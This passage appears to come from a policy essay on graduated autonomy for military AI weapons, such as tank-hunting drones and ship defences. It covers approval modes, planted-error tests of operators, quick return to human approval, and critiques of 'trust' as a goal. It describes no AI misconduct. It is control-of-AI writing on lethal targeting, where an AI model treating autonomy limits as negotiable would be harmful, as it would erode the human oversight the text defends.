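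| Act after approval | Acceptable error rates in each condition it will meet; operators catch planted errors at the planned workload | Operators miss planted errors or exceed the workload limit; near misses increase |
| Act unless stopped | An acceptable error rate even when nobody intervenes; operators stop it in time in trials, including when several alerts coincide | A late or failed stop; an unreliable radio link; more machines per operator |
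| Act within fixed limits | Trials of the whole group with the link cut, in which it keeps to its area, targets, time and number of attacks; a commander who can predict what it will meet | Any breach of the limits; new software, terrain or enemy tactics; civilians entering the area |

A unit would apply the plan separately to each kind of action in each set of conditions. The 40 tank-hunting drones could choose their own routes within fixed limits while still waiting for approval to attack. After proving reliable over empty desert, they might be allowed to attack there unless a person stops them. If refugees then moved into the area, the commander should require approval again without waiting for an accident. Some actions, such as attacks on people, should always need approval.

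A long run of operator approvals should count as evidence for giving a system more autonomy only if investigators have compared a sample of them with what the targets turned out to be. In the United States, most weapons would also need senior review before they could attack without an operator's approval, whatever the local commander thought of the results.

Reducing a system's autonomy should be quicker than increasing it. Any operator should be able to require approval again at once, because an unnecessary approval usually causes only a short delay or a missed target. Ship defences are an exception, since the crew may have no time to approve each shot. If a ship's defensive gun develops a fault, the captain can instead narrow the part of the sky where it may fire, or rely on another weapon.

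### Is trust the wrong goal?

The US Air Force wants its people to trust AI more. At a conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of Epirus, said airmen must trust their counter-drone systems because they may have only seconds to respond. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt expects people to begin in the loop and eventually to start the process and then stay out of it. Hiatt has a commercial interest, since Epirus makes directed-energy weapons that disable drones, but his argument is reasonable for base defence, where an airman who hesitates may let a drone through or waste a scarce interceptor on it. However, Hiatt describes only a move towards more autonomy, and a force also needs a way to return to closer human control.

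Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, recommends building trust through simulations and exercises for the people who will direct uncrewed jets (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). These will produce calibrated trust only if the simulated jets fail as often as real ones and in the same ways. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, adds that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents.

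A force under pressure may treat low trust as a fault in the operator. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Hegseth wants an "AI-first warfighting force". In such a force, an officer who refuses many nominations may look old-fashioned or slow, and the commander could order more training until the refusals stop, even if the officer had been right. Research on trust can lean the same way. Lushenko writes of helping service members overcome scepticism that could undermine the benefits of AI. That concern is reasonable, because people who interfere constantly can make a good machine useless, but their scepticism may also be correct if the machine performs badly.

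Benk and Sokol (2026) make a deeper objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Researchers can tell whether trust is calibrated only if they know which answers were correct and everyone agrees on the question. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker in fog whose software correctly identifies the shorter of two paths. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and injures their head. The software was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

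A strike decision can go wrong in the same way. The software may correctly identify a tank beside a house and ask the officer to approve or refuse an attack. The officer may want to wait ten minutes for a family to leave. If the screen has no option to wait, the officer has to refuse, and the records will show that the officer rejected a correct identification. Planted errors would not reveal this problem, because they test whether the officer can recognise a tank. Better software would let the officer postpone the strike, ask for another view or send a different unit.

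Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems, and identifying vehicles is often one of them. A force still needs to know whether its operators accept the software's mistakes, and the planted-error test measures that without relying on the trust they report. The force should set its targets for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and treat reported trust as a clue to their causes.

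When an operator's trust is low, investigators should check a sample of the targets the operator refused against later evidence. If most of those targets were wrong, engineers should fix the system. If most were sound, the operator may need training or more information. Where reasonable officers would disagree, the commander should clarify the orders instead of scoring the refusal as an error. Someone outside the chain of command for the strikes should make these judgements, because a commander who wants more targets has a reason to find fault with the person refusing them.
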